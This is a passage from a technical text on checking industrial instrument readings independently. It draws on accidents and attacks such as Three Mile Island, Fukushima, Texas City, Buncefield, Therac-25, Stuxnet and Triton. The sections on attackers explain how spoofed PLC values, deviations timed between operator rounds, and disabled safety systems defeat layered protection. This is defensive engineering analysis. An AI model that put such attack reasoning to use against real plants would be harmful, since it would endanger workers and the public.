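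| "Smart" transmitter on its own tapping point, with its own display, that staff can re-range remotely | Device-management software and everyone with access to it | Drift or blockage in the first instrument; false values in the PLC | One person resetting both ranges |
| Second sensor wired to the same PLC | Controller, its program, all later steps | A failed or drifting sensor | Anything an intruder does in the PLC or after it |
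| Mechanical gauge on the same blocked pipe | Tapping point and tube | Tampering with any electronics or software, while the tube is clear | The blockage, because both instruments measure trapped pressure |
| One-way data link that copies PLC values to an outside monitoring center | Everything up to the point where the data leave | Later changes to the plant's own records | Values that were already false when they were sent |
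| Handheld instrument calibrated elsewhere | The tapping point, if it uses the same one | Drift, a changed range, any false value downstream | A blocked tube, and whatever happens between visits |

People most often misjudge the one-way link, which is hardware that lets data out of the control network and nothing back in. It's a good barrier against outside intruders and it protects the copy of the data, but it doesn't make the data true. During the overpressure attack at Natanz, such a link would have delivered the looped recording to the monitoring center unaltered.

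Putting a second sensor on the same PLC is probably the most common of the six arrangements, because it is cheap and deals well with ordinary faults. It does not deal well with an intruder in the PLC.

### Three Mile Island: the signal and the valve

A reading can also fail the test because it was never connected to the process. This happened without any tampering at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

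At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Less heat was leaving the reactor's cooling water, so its pressure rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure. The reactor shut down automatically and the pressure fell. The control system then cut power to the solenoid, the electromagnet that opened the valve. The valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping.

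A light on the control panel went out. The light showed whether the solenoid had power, so it correctly indicated that the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Other instruments did respond to the leak. A temperature sensor on the discharge pipe beyond the valve read high, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and the operators were used to high readings. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main ones. The water level in the pressurizer was high because steam forming elsewhere in the cooling system was pushing water up into it. The operators had been trained to worry about overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The valve stayed open for about two hours and twenty minutes, until someone who had just arrived in the control room suspected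 it and had a second valve in the same line closed. More than a third of the cooling water was gone by then, and about half of the core melted.

The light showed a commanded state, which is what the control system had ordered. A measured state is what an instrument detects in the equipment or the process. The two agree whenever the equipment works, so operators can look at a commanded state for years without realizing that it isn't a measurement. A list of the light's dependencies would have shown the problem, because the entries for "tapping point" and "sensor" would have been blank.

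Some physical states are also better to measure than others. A switch on the valve's stem would have been an improvement on the light at Three Mile Island, but if the stem breaks away from the part that blocks the flow, the switch can indicate a closed valve while steam pours through. *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980), from the research institute EPRI, describes a more direct method, which uses vibration and sound sensors on the outside of valves or their pipes to detect the noise of flowing steam. Researchers tested it on six types of valve and recorded the background noise at two nuclear plants. An open valve was 100 to 1,000 times as loud as a closed one. In one test at a plant, the instruments immediately showed that a relief valve had not shut completely, which the light at Three Mile Island could not have shown. EPRI concluded that a quick, reliable indication would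 have led the operators there to isolate the stuck valve early.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took the same view. An item in *Task II.D* of its action plan after the accident called for every operating reactor and every applicant to have position indication for these valves in the control room. The federal regulation now specifies "direct indication", according to the NRC's *References and Guidance* page.

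Screens have made this mistake easier to repeat, because a programmer can make a valve symbol change color as soon as the PLC issues the command. An intruder who stops the command from reaching the valve then doesn't need to falsify the symbol.

### Whether analog is safer

The misleading light at Three Mile Island contained no software, which should cast some doubt on the common advice that analog instruments are the safe ones. The water-level gauges in boiling-water reactors are a better test of that advice because, unlike the light, they measure the process, and they have still failed together.

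As the NRC's *Issue 101* explains, these gauges compare the water in the reactor with the water in a reference column, a vertical pipe that is supposed to be full at all times. A sensor measures the difference in pressure between the two. A meter of cold water exerts about 0.1 bar, so, leaving aside the effect of temperature:

water level = height of reference column − (pressure difference ÷ 0.1 bar per meter)

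With a 10-meter reference column and 6 meters of water in the reactor, the pressure difference is 0.4 bar and the gauge correctly shows 6 meters. If 3 meters of water boil out of the reference column, the difference falls to 0.1 bar and the gauge shows 9 meters, although the reactor still holds 6. Every instrument connected to that column makes the same error, whether it has a needle or a screen, and a typical reactor of this kind has only two columns. In some older plants, one broken column alone could keep the emergency cooling from starting when the water was low.

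This happened at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. Early on March 12, the water-level reading at Unit 1 rose to 1.3 meters above the top of the fuel and stayed there for more than five hours. TEPCO, the plant's operator, later found that this roughly matched what the gauge would show if the reference column had lost much of its water and the real level had dropped below the gauge's lower connection to the reactor. The two channels differed by about 0.8 meters. TEPCO suggests that one reference column lost less water because its pipe was about 3 meters longer. The channels had separate columns, but the same heat was drying out both, so a list of dependencies should also include the surroundings.

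Workers could not check the gauge until May, when TEPCO (2011) reports that the gauge's calibration was within tolerance. They also connected a temporary pressure sensor, which went off the scale at more than 1 bar, and TEPCO concluded that the water was more than 5 meters below the top of the fuel. That finding forced the company to revise its plan for flooding the reactor, the Press Herald reported. A pressure difference that large requires about 10 meters of water in the reference column, so someone must have refilled the column by then. The electronics had worked properly throughout the two months.

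In the early 1990s the American regulator, the NRC, warned that gas dissolved in a reference column could give a falsely high level reading after a rapid drop in pressure. It thought the gauges were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount, because each column would hold a different quantity of gas, and it expected operators to notice the mismatch. The NRC describes how they were then to flood the reactor and go by the pressure in the containment building, a physically different measurement. That advice is sound, but the Fukushima readings show a limit to relying on mismatches. From the gap of 0.8 meters, the staff could tell that at least one channel was wrong, but not that both were wrong by much more.

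Most of the affected plants fixed the gas problem by feeding a constant trickle of water through the columns, but this introduced another shared dependency. At the Susquehanna plant in 1993, engineers working on the modification found that if an operator closed one manual valve by mistake, every instrument on that column would show a low water level and a high pressure, according to the NRC.

Digital instruments can also be independent of each other. Two digital pressure transmitters from different manufacturers, on separate tapping points, with separate power and displays and no common configuration tool, have less in common than two dial gauges on one tube. The NRC accepted this argument after some hesitation. In 1993 its staff proposed that a reactor's backup displays and controls "shall be hardwired". The commissioners reduced this to general guidance, to apply case by case, as the NRC's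 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recalls in its letter on *SECY-22-0076* (2022). Under the current policy, set out in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023), the displays must be independent of the main digital system and different enough that the same fault is unlikely to affect both, but they don't have to be hardwired.

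The committee still thought a manual backup without software was an important principle. Software fails in ways that relays don't. For instance, a processor can lock up silently or run out of time before completing all its safety functions. The NRC's policy is also about accidental failures. The title of its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) limits it to "latent design defects". Two systems that are unlikely to fail together by accident may still be easy for one intruder to reach.

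Analog instruments have a narrow advantage against attackers. A dial gauge has no program or network connection, so anyone who wants to falsify it has to go to it. An intruder working from another country would therefore need a different and riskier kind of compromise. The gauge offers no extra protection against a clogged tube or a dishonest technician. A plant should first look at what each instrument depends on. If an analog and a digital instrument are equally independent of the measurement they check, the analog one is the better choice against remote attack.

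### What full independence would cost

The main objection to all this is the expense. A large plant measures thousands of quantities, and giving each one a second tapping point, cable, display and maintenance team would be absurd. Extra equipment also makes a plant more complicated, which can cause problems, as it did in the Susquehanna case.

Even the nuclear industry, which spends more on safety than most, has been reluctant to pay for independent measurement. In *Issue 101*, the NRC estimated that the weakness in the reference columns might cause one core melt per 100,000 years of reactor operation, and that fixing it would cost about $1 million per reactor. The risk estimate assumed a 10% chance that operators would respond wrongly to contradictory gauges, a figure based on judgment. The NRC gave the problem high priority but closed it in 1989 without new requirements, because it judged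 existing designs, training and emergency procedures adequate. The rule that followed Three Mile Island also met resistance. In 2004 the BWR Owners' Group, an association of reactor owners, reviewed the benefits of a separate valve-position system and submitted *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System*.

The usual reply is that a plant needs independent measurements only for the few variables that mark the boundary of serious harm. If the pressure in a vessel is within safe limits, a false reading somewhere upstream may ruin a batch, but it won't burst the vessel. Nuclear regulation already works roughly this way. The NRC's *Instrumentation for Light Water Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* covers the variables operators need during an accident, and the policy Veil describes requires separate displays only for critical safety functions and the measurements that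 support them. A short list also makes the analysis feasible. An engineer can trace the dependencies of ten gauges by hand, whereas Shinohara and colleagues point out that computing the security index is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the system grows.

This reply seems right to the extent that someone has chosen the right variables to measure, which is a task for cyber-informed engineering. At Three Mile Island, the operators treated the pressurizer's water level as a guide to how much water was in the reactor. After the accident, the NRC had operators instructed not to rely on that level alone, but to check the pressure and other readings as well. A second, fully independent gauge on the pressurizer would not have helped that morning, because the level really was high. The gauge would have confirmed it and given the operators one more reason to cut back the cooling water.

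## Mechanical gauges, manual samples and human rounds

A remote intruder cannot falsify the reading on a mechanical dial gauge, but this helps only if the gauge is accurate and someone reads it in time to act. Most mechanical gauges can be wrong for months while showing a normal value.

### How the instruments work

The usual pressure gauge needs no power. It contains a Bourdon tube, a flattened metal tube bent into a C and closed at one end. Pressure inside straightens the tube slightly, and a link and gears turn this small movement into the sweep of a pointer.

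Makers give accuracy as a percentage of span, the full range of the scale. According to the gauge maker Ashcroft, a Class 1.0 gauge under the European standard may be off by 1% of span anywhere on the dial, while the American grades A to C allow more error near the ends than in the middle. Another maker, WIKA, gives an accuracy of 1% for its 4-inch dials. One of its cheaper gauges can be off by 3% near the ends, plus 0.4% for every 10°C above or below 20°C. Suppose this cheaper gauge, with a 0–10 bar scale, was on the pipe that held 8 bar while the screen showed 5, in a pump room at 50°C. The gauge could have been off by about 0.4 bar, while the screen was off by 3 bar.

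A gauge's scale matters more than its accuracy class. WIKA rates its smaller dials for steady pressure up to three-quarters of full scale, which is 7.5 bar on a 0–10 bar gauge. If an attacker held the pipe at 8 bar for weeks, the gauge's tube could bend permanently, so a 0–16 bar gauge would be better.

The simplest instrument for measuring liquid level is a sight glass, a transparent tube connected to the vessel at the top and bottom. The liquid in the tube rises to the same height as the liquid in the vessel if both have the same density. *Measurement and Control Basics* gives a general limit for such tubes of 450 psi (31 bar) at about 200°C. *Working Guide to Process Equipment* explains that the glass measures a pressure difference, so its reading depends on the density of the liquid inside it. In the book's example, a tower holds a watery solution (density 0.98, where water is 1) with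 a lighter oil (0.60) floating on it, and only the solution gets into the glass. If half a meter of solution lies above the lower connection, with a meter of oil on top, the glass shows about 1.1 meters when the true level is 1.5.

A magnetic level gauge replaces the glass with a metal tube. A float inside carries a magnet, which turns small colored flags on the outside as the float rises and falls. This keeps hot or poisonous liquid behind metal, and staff can read the flags from across a room. But the float works only within a limited range of liquid densities.

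A bimetal thermometer contains a bimetallic element, which *Instruments for Measurement and Control* describes as two strips of metal, welded together, that expand at very different rates when heated. If the strips are wound into a coil, a change in temperature twists the coil and turns a pointer.

To measure speed, a technician can press the tip of a mechanical tachometer against the end of a turning shaft, or point a stroboscope at it. A stroboscope is a flashing lamp. A mark on the shaft appears to stand still when the lamp flashes once per turn, but also when it flashes once every two or three turns, so it's easy to read half the true speed. To avoid this, the technician finds two neighboring flash rates that freeze the mark, a higher one (F₁) and a lower one (F₂):

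true speed = F₁ × F₂ ÷ (F₁ − F₂)

If the mark appears to stand still at 1,500 flashes a minute and, as the flash rate is lowered, next at 1,000, the shaft is turning at 3,000 rpm. Neither instrument works on a rotor sealed inside a casing, as in a gas centrifuge.

Some quantities, such as the chlorine in drinking water, can be checked by hand with a sample. A technician fills a bottle at a tap, adds a reagent that turns pink and compares the color with a scale. The result does not depend on the plant's online chlorine analyzer. But if technicians also use the hand test to calibrate the analyzer, one bad batch of reagent makes both wrong. The hand test's worst error occurs at dangerous doses, because very high chlorine bleaches the dye and the sample can look as if it contained almost none.

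| Instrument | Typical accuracy | How it goes wrong unnoticed | A quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourdon gauge | 1–3% of span | A blocked connection traps an old pressure; overload has bent the tube | Shut it off, vent it, and see whether it drops to zero and comes back |
| Sight glass | About 1 cm, if the densities match | The lower connection clogs; a glass full of clear liquid looks empty | Drain the glass and watch it refill |
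| Magnetic level gauge | About 1 cm | The float sticks, leaks or has the wrong weight for the liquid | Drain the tube and watch the flags |
| Bimetal thermometer | 1–2% of span | The stem doesn't reach the flowing liquid; a knock has shifted the pointer | Compare it with a second thermometer |
| Stroboscope | Well under 1% | The mark freezes at a fraction of the true speed | Find a second flash rate that freezes it |
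| Hand-tested sample | Often 10–20% | Old reagent, stale water in the tap, bleached dye | Flush the tap; dilute the sample and repeat |

### The odds that a round catches a deviation

In many plants, technicians walk a fixed route every few hours and write down what the gauges show. Suppose they read a gauge at intervals of T, and a deviation that lasts for a time d begins at a moment unrelated to their schedule. The wait until the next reading is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. They catch the deviation if the wait is shorter than d, so:

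chance of catching it = d ÷ T, up to a maximum of 1

Stuxnet's fast run lasted 15 minutes, so a reading every two hours would have a 15 ÷ 120, or 12.5%, chance of catching one. Over six runs, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.875⁶, or about 55%. At Stuxnet's pace, six fast runs would have taken most of a year.

| Time between readings | One 15-minute deviation | At least one of six | One two-hour deviation |
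|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 12.5% | 55% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 82% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 98% | 100% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that whoever sees a wrong value notices and reports it. If that happens only half the time, the 12.5% becomes about 6% and the 55% becomes 32%. The figures also assume that the attacker doesn't know the schedule. An attacker who does can start a 15-minute run just after one reading and finish before the next, so the chance of catching it drops to zero. Taking readings at random times restores the chance to roughly d/T.

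A reading can reveal a dangerous deviation too late to prevent damage. To be sure of preventing it, the interval between readings plus the response time must be shorter than the time to harm, which runs from the start of the deviation to irreversible damage. For example, rounds every two hours cannot be relied on to protect a vessel that bursts 20 minutes after a deviation begins.

A peak-hold instrument makes detection much more likely. On a dial gauge, it can be a loose second needle that the main pointer pushes up the scale and leaves at the highest value. Whoever makes the next round can then see evidence of even a brief deviation, provided the gauge was quick enough to follow it and nobody has reset the needle. A maximum needle doesn't show when the peak occurred or whether a machine ran too slowly.

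A chart recorder's pen draws the value on a slowly turning sheet of paper, which staff can later compare with the computer's trend. On a circular chart that turns once a day, 15 minutes takes up about 6.5 mm at a radius of 10 cm, which is easy to see. On a weekly chart, it takes up less than 1 mm. Comparing the records a few hours late still helps against brief, repeated sabotage like the speed changes at Natanz, but not against a single deviation that does all the damage.

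Two accidents in 2005 each developed over more than two hours, slowly enough that a correct hourly reading would have caught either one if the person taking it had understood it.

### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling tower

On March 23, 2005, BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was restarting a distillation tower 52 meters tall. Liquid hydrocarbons went in, and for about three hours almost nothing came out. The level transmitter covered only a 1.5-meter stretch near the bottom. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official investigation, reconstructed the true levels:

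| Time | Transmitter reading | Level this indicated | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

At 1:14 p.m. the liquid ran over the top into the vapor line. Minutes later it was gushing from a vent stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapor. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

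The reading fell because of the way the transmitter worked. It used a displacer, a body that hangs in the liquid and loses apparent weight as the liquid rises around it. ICEweb's *A Practical Overview of Level Continuous Measurement Technologies* warns that the liquid must keep the same density for such readings to be repeatable. Once the displacer was completely submerged, extra liquid above it made no difference, and only the density did. The investigators' tests showed that the submerged instrument would read 100% at a density of 0.705 and 78% at 0.55, which fits a simple proportion:

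reading when submerged = density ÷ 0.705

The liquid in the base of the tower was at roughly 149°C, where its density was about 0.55. The level transmitter was in effect measuring temperature, and its reading fell because a furnace was heating the liquid. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right.

Nobody had tampered with the equipment. The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid, and was filed in an engineer's office, where the technicians who calibrated the transmitter didn't normally see it.

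The tower had two other ways to detect a high level, and neither depended on the transmitter's signal. One was a hardwired backup alarm that should have sounded at 2.4 meters, but worn and misaligned parts had probably jammed it. The other was a sight glass, which had been too dirty to read for years. The operator knew about the glass and didn't ask anyone to check it.

The broken hardwired alarm did more harm than a missing one would have, because the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. It was set at the equivalent of 78%, but it had stayed silent during the night when another crew filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%. The operators didn't know the set point, which was in neither the procedure nor the training materials, and they didn't notice the contradiction. A second alarm, driven by the transmitter, had been on since 3:09 a.m., but the day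 shift learned little from it because crews routinely filled the tower past that point.

The neglect was partly due to leaks in the valves that isolated the transmitter and the sight glass from the tower, which kept technicians from working on either instrument while the unit was running. BP replaced these valves during the shutdown, but supervisors decided there was no time to repair the transmitter, and nobody cleaned the glass. Technicians also needed a readable glass to calibrate the transmitter, so the two instruments were not fully independent. On the day before the explosion, technicians had begun testing the critical alarms when a supervisor told them the unit was starting up and there was no time for more tests. The supervisor then initialed the procedure to show that the checks were complete.

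A 1993 hazard study listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a safety review cited the transmitter and alarm as grounds for ruling out overfilling. But the refinery never put the instruments on its list of critical instruments, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of any work on the transmitter in the previous five years.

### Buncefield: a switch disabled by its test lever

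Almost nine months later, a gasoline tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London while filling overnight from a pipeline. Tank 912 held 6 million liters and had a servo gauge, in which a motor raises and lowers a small body on a wire to follow the liquid's surface. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. on December 11, according to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the British regulators of major hazard sites. This time the false reading stayed constant while the level rose. By 5:37 gasoline was spilling from vents in the roof. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapor. The explosion injured more than 40 people and the fire burned for five days, but nobody died.

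The French Ministry of Environment's *Explosions followed by fire outbreak at an oil storage depot* (2007) reports a stuck reading of two-thirds of capacity and an inflow of 550 cubic meters an hour. At that rate, about 1,400 cubic meters entered the tank between 3:05 a.m., when the gauge stuck, and the overflow, so the tank was probably closer to three-quarters full at 3:05. By 5 a.m. it would have been about 94% full, while the screen still showed the 3:05 level. The gauge system's three high-level alarms all used the same stuck reading.

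The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded its own alarm. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it would lift a hanging weight and trip the switch. An outside lever let technicians simulate this to test the switch. The switch couldn't trip with the lever down, and only a padlock held the lever in its normal horizontal position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off.

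After each test, the technicians left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall there, so the switch could pass its test and be useless hours later. A proof test therefore has to include a check on how the tester leaves the device. The lever test also didn't check whether the lid had sunk, in which case nothing would have lifted the weight. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping, which is a more reliable fix than telling people to replace the padlock.

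Having two devices made it easier to tolerate faults in each. According to the Competent Authority, the unreliable gauge and the often inoperable switch each increased dependence on the other. In 2004, staff knew by the first week of April that the tank's previous switch wasn't working, but the tank stayed in use and nobody fitted a new one until July 1. Another busy gasoline tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months.

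### What people do when readings conflict

In accident reports, operators fairly consistently find a familiar explanation for an odd gauge reading and carry on, as they did at Three Mile Island with the hot discharge pipe. These reports are a skewed sample, because when someone believes the odd reading and stops the process, there is usually no accident to investigate.

At Texas City the operator had closed the outlet valve and knew it was shut, yet the screen showed about 4,100 barrels a day flowing out. That reading was plainly wrong, but it didn't lead him to doubt the level reading. At 12:41 p.m. the tower's pressure jumped because the rising liquid was squeezing the nitrogen trapped above it. The crew had seen high pressure in earlier startups and attributed it to overheating at the bottom. They opened a vent and the pressure fell, which seemed to confirm their explanation. It would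 be unfair to call the operator careless, since he was running three units, was probably short of sleep, and had to check separate screens for the flow into and out of the tower.

A level gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors often raised it to its top position and let it settle again, which usually restored the reading. Because the reading had returned, they didn't always log the fault, and the operations manager didn't know how often it happened. Process Engineering's *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems* (2007) reports that the official investigation board thought servo gauges were vulnerable to several kinds of failure, so the sticking deserved more attention than it got.

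Some supervisors distrusted the system. One asked for a backup switch, and the supervisors kept a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full. But in practice they filled tanks by waiting for the alarms. On the night of the accident, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of four stacked windows on the only screen. Correct information was available elsewhere. According to the French Ministry of Environment, temperature records from the pipeline and the tank later confirmed that the tank had filled.

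A round is therefore much more useful if somebody is assigned to compare the two values. The technician should write down the gauge reading before hearing the control room's figure, because a person who expects 5 bar is likely to read 5 bar off a trembling needle. The log sheet should also state the largest acceptable difference. For the pipe with the cheap gauge, 0.5 bar would be reasonable. If software reads the dial through a camera, the comparison also depends on that software.

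The person who finds a disagreement also needs the authority and the means to act on it. The supervisors at Buncefield controlled only one of the depot's three pipelines, and a different one was filling Tank 912. They understood that the other two had priority, because slowing them could bring a financial penalty. To stop those two in an emergency, they had to phone another terminal or get someone to a manual call point on the neighboring site, unless the independent switch stopped them automatically. The tank screens had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that.

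Henry Kister, a distillation tower expert cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, has a stricter rule that plants should "refrain from proceeding with a startup when a reliable level indication is absent." This would have stopped the restart at Texas City before any liquid went in, because staff had already reported that the transmitter was inaccurate and the sight glass was unreadable. Rules like this cost money because mechanical gauges fail too, and a plant that stops whenever a gauge disagrees with the screen will sometimes stop when the screen was right.

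## Hardwired interlocks and mechanical protection

A gauge helps only if someone reads it, believes it and acts in time. Protective devices act automatically when the process crosses a fixed limit. A relief valve opens or a switch stops a motor, whatever the operator display shows.

Giving a correct reading and acting on it are separate functions, and a plant can have either without the other. A relief valve set at 10 bar gives no reading, so a pipe can stay at 8 bar for weeks without anyone finding out. A gauge can correctly show 12 bar but can't stop the vessel from bursting. Which function is more useful depends largely on how quickly harm can occur. A vessel that can burst within minutes needs a device that acts automatically. If damage builds up over months, a correct reading is more useful, because there may be no moment at which a device should trip.

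### Three devices without a program

In the usual relief valve, a spring holds a disc down over an opening in a pipe or vessel. The fluid pushes the disc up with a force equal to its pressure times the area of the opening. Suppose the relief valve on the 5 bar water pipe has an opening of 5 cm² and a spring set to push down with 500 newtons. At 5 bar, the water pushes up with 250 newtons and the valve stays shut. At 10 bar the forces are equal, and any further rise lifts the disc and lets water escape to a drain or back to the pump's inlet. If the valve can pass as much water as the pump delivers, the pressure stops rising. The disc drops back once the pressure has fallen somewhat below 10 bar.

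Deposits can stick a relief valve's disc to its seat, and someone can close a hand valve beneath the relief valve and forget to reopen it. The escaping fluid also has to go somewhere harmless. At Texas City, the tower's relief valves opened as designed, and the liquid they released gushed from the vent stack.

Steam turbines have a different problem. A turbine that suddenly loses its load can speed up within seconds until it flies apart. In a mechanical overspeed trip, a small bolt sits in a hole across the shaft, with its center of mass slightly off the axis, and a spring holds it in. Rotation pulls it outward:

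force = mass × distance from the axis × (angular speed)²

For a 100-gram bolt whose center of mass is 1 cm off the axis, the outward force is about 99 newtons at 3,000 rpm and 119 newtons at 3,300 rpm. If the spring holds the bolt with 119 newtons, the bolt starts to move when the turbine runs 10% too fast. The force increases as the bolt moves away from the axis, so with a suitable spring the bolt snaps out fully. Its tip hits a lever, the lever releases a latch, and a second spring slams the steam valve shut.

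A pressure switch also has a diaphragm and a spring, but their movement opens an electrical contact. The pump's motor draws its current through a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The electromagnet's current passes through a PLC-operated contact and then the pressure switch, so the motor runs only while both are closed. At 9 bar the diaphragm opens the pressure switch, the electromagnet loses current, the contactor springs open and the pump stops. On a small motor, the pressure switch can carry the motor current itself. The PLC can still stop the pump, but can't start it while the pressure switch is open. The pressure soon falls and the switch closes again, so the circuit normally includes a latch that keeps the pump off until someone presses a reset button.

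The wiring is as important as the switch. Many plants connect the same kind of switch to a PLC input and rely on the program to stop the motor. The installation looks the same at the pipe, but the interlock is then software, and an intruder can disable it by rewriting the program.

### Safe states and voting

The pump circuit is de-energize-to-trip, which means that loss of current triggers the protective action. A broken wire or a failed power supply stops the pump just as high pressure does, and the stoppage prompts someone to investigate. In an energize-to-trip circuit, current must flow to trigger the protective action, such as releasing fire-fighting gas into a room. A broken wire then disables the protection without any outward sign. Designers accept this where a mistaken trip would be dangerous, and they add a circuit that checks the wiring continuously.

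Cutting power to a machine protects it only if stopping is safe. At Natanz, a relay that cut the motor supply above, say, 1,100 Hz would have interrupted Stuxnet's overspeed attack, but the rotors would then have coasted down through the critical speeds at which they can break.

A single switch can also fail in either direction, by not responding to a real high pressure or by tripping without one. Suppose that at any moment each switch has a 1% chance of each fault, and that the faults are unrelated:

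| Arrangement | Misses a real high pressure | Trips by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1% | 1% |
| Two switches, either can trip | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two switches, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three switches, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last arrangement, two-out-of-three voting, is the only one that improves both figures. If p is the chance that one switch fails, the chance that at least two fail is 3p² − 2p³. Three relays, A, B and C, can do the voting without a computer. Each switch keeps one relay energized, and the relays' contacts form three parallel current paths, through A and B, B and C, and A and C. One path still carries current if a single relay drops out, but losing two relays breaks all three paths and trips the plant.

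As with redundant gauges, these figures do not hold when switches fail from a shared cause. If one failure in ten affects all three switches, the chance of missing a real high pressure rises to about 0.12%, four times the figure in the table.

### Programmable safety systems and dormant failures

Most large process plants now rely on a programmable safety instrumented system (SIS) for protection, with its own sensors, logic and valves. According to Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems*, the SIS monitors whether process values stay within set limits. If they don't, it raises alarms and brings the plant to a safe state.

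| | Mechanical device | Relay circuit | Programmable SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions it can combine | One | A few | Hundreds |
| Faults it reveals by itself | Almost none | Lost power, broken wires | Many electronic faults |
| How to change a limit | Tools, at the device | Tools, at the switch or cabinet | Engineering software |
| Record of a trip | Usually none | Usually none | Time-stamped log |

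Revealing its own faults is a real advantage, because a protective device does nothing for years and can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ per year, and technicians carry out a proof test every T years and repair what they find. The chance that the device has failed is zero just after a test and about λT just before the next one, so on average:

chance of failure when needed ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

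For a relief valve that sticks once in 50 years (λ = 0.02) and is tested every year, the chance is 0.01. If it is tested every five years, the chance is 0.05. The approximation works when λT is small. The exact figure for five years is 0.048. It also assumes that the test would find the fault and that the tester leaves the device working, which wasn't the case at Buncefield.

A programmable system with the same failure rate might detect 90% of its dangerous faults immediately. The remaining faults would occur at 0.002 per year, and with a yearly test the chance of failure would be 0.001, a tenth of the valve's. A good programmable system can therefore protect against accidents better than the valve does.

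### What an attacker does to the arithmetic

Safety engineers estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the frequency of the event that starts it by the chance that each protective layer fails. Suppose a control fault that could burst a vessel happens once in ten years. The vessel has three layers of protection:

| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Event that starts it | 0.1 per year | The attacker causes it |
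| Operators fail to respond to the alarm | 0.1 | 1 |
| SIS fails | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Result | 0.000001 per year | 0.01 per attack |

The vessel is calculated to burst by accident once in a million years. But an attacker who controls the plant's computers can start the event, suppress the alarm and disable the SIS, leaving only the valve to protect the vessel. One such attack in a hundred would burst the vessel, whereas every attack would if there were no valve. If an attack came once a decade, the vessel would burst about once in a thousand years, a thousand times the calculated rate.

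An attacker won't necessarily defeat the valve by trying a hundred times. Most of the 0.01 probability of failure is the chance that the valve has stuck since its last test, so a valve that opens on the first attempt will probably open on the second.

### Therac-25: interlocks that hid a fault

The argument for keeping hardware holds even without attackers. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine gave six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing or seriously injuring patients. The machine could treat people with electrons, or with X-rays made by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

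At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator who corrected the treatment type quickly at the keyboard could leave the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, set up partly for one treatment and partly for the other. The console then reported that the patient had received much less than the prescribed dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against a mismatched setup. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, so no separate device stopped the beam when the reading was wrong.

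*The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences to blown fuses. Years of use without an overdose therefore made the software look safer than it was, and the manufacturer removed the interlocks in the Therac-25. An interlock can hide faults in the system it protects unless someone investigates each time it trips.

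Coding errors of this kind are unusual, however. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as ones that omit a condition nobody thought of. A separate device is valuable because better programming won't supply a missing requirement, but an engineer who hasn't thought of a condition won't install a switch for it either.

In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that survive. An NRC notice (1993) gives an example. On March 13, 1993, a technician at the Maine Yankee nuclear plant rebooted a control processor to clear some alarms. The reboot disabled the diverse scram system, a backup for shutting down the reactor, and nobody realized until the next day.

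### Triton: an attack on the safety system itself

In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system (SIS) at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the malware they used, now usually called Triton. It was built only for Schneider Electric's Triconex and let the attackers replace the safety system's logic. McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* dates the attack to August 2017, and it became public in December.

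The plant discovered the attack because it went wrong and caused the safety system to shut the process down, as Threatpost's *Understanding Triton and the Missing Final Stage of the Attack* recounts. FireEye, the security company that investigated, traced the shutdown to a failed comparison check between the programs on the controllers' redundant processors. Responders later said that an earlier shutdown, in June, had been mistaken for an ordinary equipment fault.

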